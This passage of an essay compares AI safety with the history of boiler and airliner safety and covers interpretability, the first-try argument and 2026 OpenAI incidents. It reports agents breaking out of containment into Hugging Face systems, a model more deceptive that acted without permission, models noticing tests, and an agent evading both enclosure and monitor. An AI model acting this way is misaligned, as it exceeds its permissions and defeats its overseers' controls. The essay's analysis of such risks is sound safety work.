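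Rules from 1978 required aircraft manufacturers to estimate how fast cracks grow and schedule inspections to match. Suppose a crack takes 9,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can see to a dangerous length. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives about three chances to find it. If each inspection catches nine cracks in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. The growth rate comes from measurement, and the inspector doesn't need to know when the crack began. Even with these rules, many small cracks joined up in an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii in 1988. Part of the cabin roof tore off, and a flight attendant died.

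The Comet's designers knew that fatigue could cause such a disaster, but they couldn't calculate where and when it would happen. Aerodynamics didn't help, since the air flowed round the Comet much as they expected. Fatigue in pressure cabins became a priority only after two crashes had killed 56 people, and later accidents showed what the new rules had missed. Boilers and airliners both required theory about particular parts and failures, but never a complete account of the device. Worden is right if he means that engineers needed that much theory, but the two histories don't support the stronger claim that engineers have always understood what they made.

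### Whether such ignorance is new

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". If he means only that nobody can explain why a useful product works, there are many precedents. Appert sold preserved food without knowing about microbes. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how they cause unconsciousness. Chemists made aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane worked out how it produces its main effects in 1971.

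Amodei's better reason for treating AI as different is that nobody designs its internal structure. Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, whereas AI developers set the conditions for training and the structure emerges. He compares this to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. But the comparison also provides a precedent, since breeders produced sheepdogs by choosing which puppies to keep, without knowing about genes or what goes on in a dog's brain.

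People had thousands of years to learn what dogs do, though, and one generation of dogs is much like the last. A medicine also stays the same molecule from the trial to the pharmacy, so a company can learn about its common side effects without knowing how it works. AI seems new in that developers sell a poorly understood product for such a wide range of uses and replace it within months. Amodei's sentence exaggerates the history, but earlier makers who lacked an explanation usually had much more time to gather experience.

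### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained network. In 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" in one of its models. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a person would recognize, such as hesitation or the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. They also traced a few chains of features. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped produce "Austin".

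In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams found it, some with the help of such methods. However, Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion features or more. If so, the 30 million features would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. A safety case has to show that something is absent, such as a tendency to deceive users, and nobody can establish that by examining a few per cent of a model's features.

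In 2026, Biderman and colleagues gave a more sceptical account of the evidence. One of the best-understood mechanisms in language models is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps the model repeat what came after it. Researchers have watched induction heads form early in training, just as models become better at using patterns in a prompt. Other researchers changed when a model developed an internal representation of grammar, and its grammatical ability changed accordingly. That supports a causal claim much better than observing the finished network could.

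Most studies of the mechanisms inside AI models examine a single model. The same general mechanisms often appear in models of other sizes, but the neurons that carry them out vary. The method that Anthropic used to find features can give different features when researchers start it from different random numbers. It even produces plausible features from an untrained network. An interpretation that makes sense to a person may therefore reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Biderman and colleagues propose the stricter test of whether an interpretation predicts how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, including where it will fail.

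Worden thinks no research can produce a usable theory of a large network, because the theory would have to include all of the network's connection strengths. The number of parts isn't a good enough reason, since a fireman can tell from a single gauge whether a boiler is close to bursting. Nobody knows whether networks have similarly simple quantities that would indicate danger. Scaling laws show at least one simple regularity, in average error, but any theory of deep learning based on it might still explain little about rare failures.

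Amodei expected interpretability to become something like a reliable brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but he worried that this could be too late.

### Whether there will be a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that AI developers can learn as boiler-makers did. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare AI safety research to alchemy, as Rahimi had compared machine learning in general. They think researchers in the field have hopeful ideas but lack the established knowledge to work out whether any of those ideas will succeed.

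Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that developers have to get their methods right on the first AI system strong enough to overpower people. Developers can correct a fault in a weaker system and try again, but a fault in the strong one might leave nobody able to correct it. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on weaker systems, even though those systems can't overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs. Engineers have lost probes even though they understood the physics very well.

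Steamboats became safer even though boiler-makers in 1830 also had little theory to work from, so the comparison with alchemy doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. The argument about timing is much stronger. Boilers and airliners became safer because each disaster was limited and left people who could investigate it. If the first serious failure of an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate it or set up inspections.

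OpenAI has defended the more familiar view that developers can make AI safe by steady engineering. It once saw human-level AI as a sudden event but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it measures risks throughout training and use and tries to act before they fully materialize. If abilities grow gradually, early failures should be small and give warning of later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a company following this approach will inevitably respond too late.

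Both sides can learn from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and the agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest planned run while it improved its controls. In September, a settings mistake briefly gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no internet access for the models.

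Supporters of steady engineering can point out that the failures were limited, that people found them, and that OpenAI changed its methods. But the changes after July didn't prevent another escape in September, much as the repairs after the Elba crash didn't prevent the one near Naples. Singh also reports that outside evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system after training had resumed. The incidents show that some failures are small enough to learn from, but not that enough of them will come before the first very large one.

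They also bear on Worden's proposed solution. He thinks a developer could make a safety case for a network that nobody understands by enclosing it in a system that people do understand, which would prevent harm whatever the network does. The enclosure in July was conventional computer security, which people understand far better than neural networks, and it still failed. Worden adds that if an AI system deals with people, the enclosure needs a model of human society as well as of physical objects, which is much harder to build.

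OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on an enclosure alone. The company combines it with monitoring, training and other protections, because it can't yet rely fully on models to behave as intended. If three layers each independently missed one dangerous action in a hundred, only one in a million would get past all three. But layers can fail together, since an agent looking for a way out of the enclosure may find one that also avoids the monitor.

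### Testing something that may notice the test

The Comet's test section misled engineers because its history differed from that of the real cabins, and early simulators misled pilots about stalls. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a fatigue crack in metal grows at the same rate whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be of some use, but it is clearly unreliable.

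Tests are still useful. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that when it built tests from real incidents and improved a model's results on them, the model also behaved more safely in use. It then replayed situations where the model had misbehaved and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. This is good evidence about failures OpenAI already knew of, though the company was judging its own work.

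In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, as Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This doesn't show how many faults the tests missed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and to hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that score it during training. If the programs saw that reasoning, training might teach the model to leave out any mention of cheating, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

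### A new model every few months

A test result applies to the thing tested. When Hartford's inspectors learned where one kind of boiler tended to rust, they could use that knowledge on similar boilers for decades. De Havilland took four years to get a redesigned Comet into regular service. But less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rejected its successor, which had become worse in ways that matter for safety. A million conversations without a disaster are good evidence about the model used in them, but much weaker evidence about the next one.

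How much this matters depends on how well the lessons carry over. Suppose the first of a series of powerful models has a 5 per cent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster. If developers learn nothing that applies to the next model, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

If developers instead learn enough from each model to halve the risk of the next, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many models they build. Nobody knows the real figures, and Yudkowsky and Soares would put the starting risk far higher. Biderman and colleagues' case for a theory of training is strongest here, because developers could use a theory to apply lessons from one model to another in a way that they can't with a list of patches. Slower releases would also help, by giving developers more time to learn from each model.

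### OpenAI's north star

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable. The guidelines cover training environments, containment, monitoring, approval by senior staff and the investigation of incidents, but not yet how companies use or release the finished models.

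Mowshowitz thinks the list is good, but that following all of it wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Boiler inspectors similarly recorded defects in boilers that hadn't exploded, which gave them far more to learn from than the explosions alone.

OpenAI's measures resemble the margins and inspections that made boilers safer before anyone could explain every explosion. But the boiler code could use a safety factor of five because engineers could measure the strength of the plate and calculate the stress on it. AI developers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they have no comparable measure of how close it is to a failure they haven't seen.
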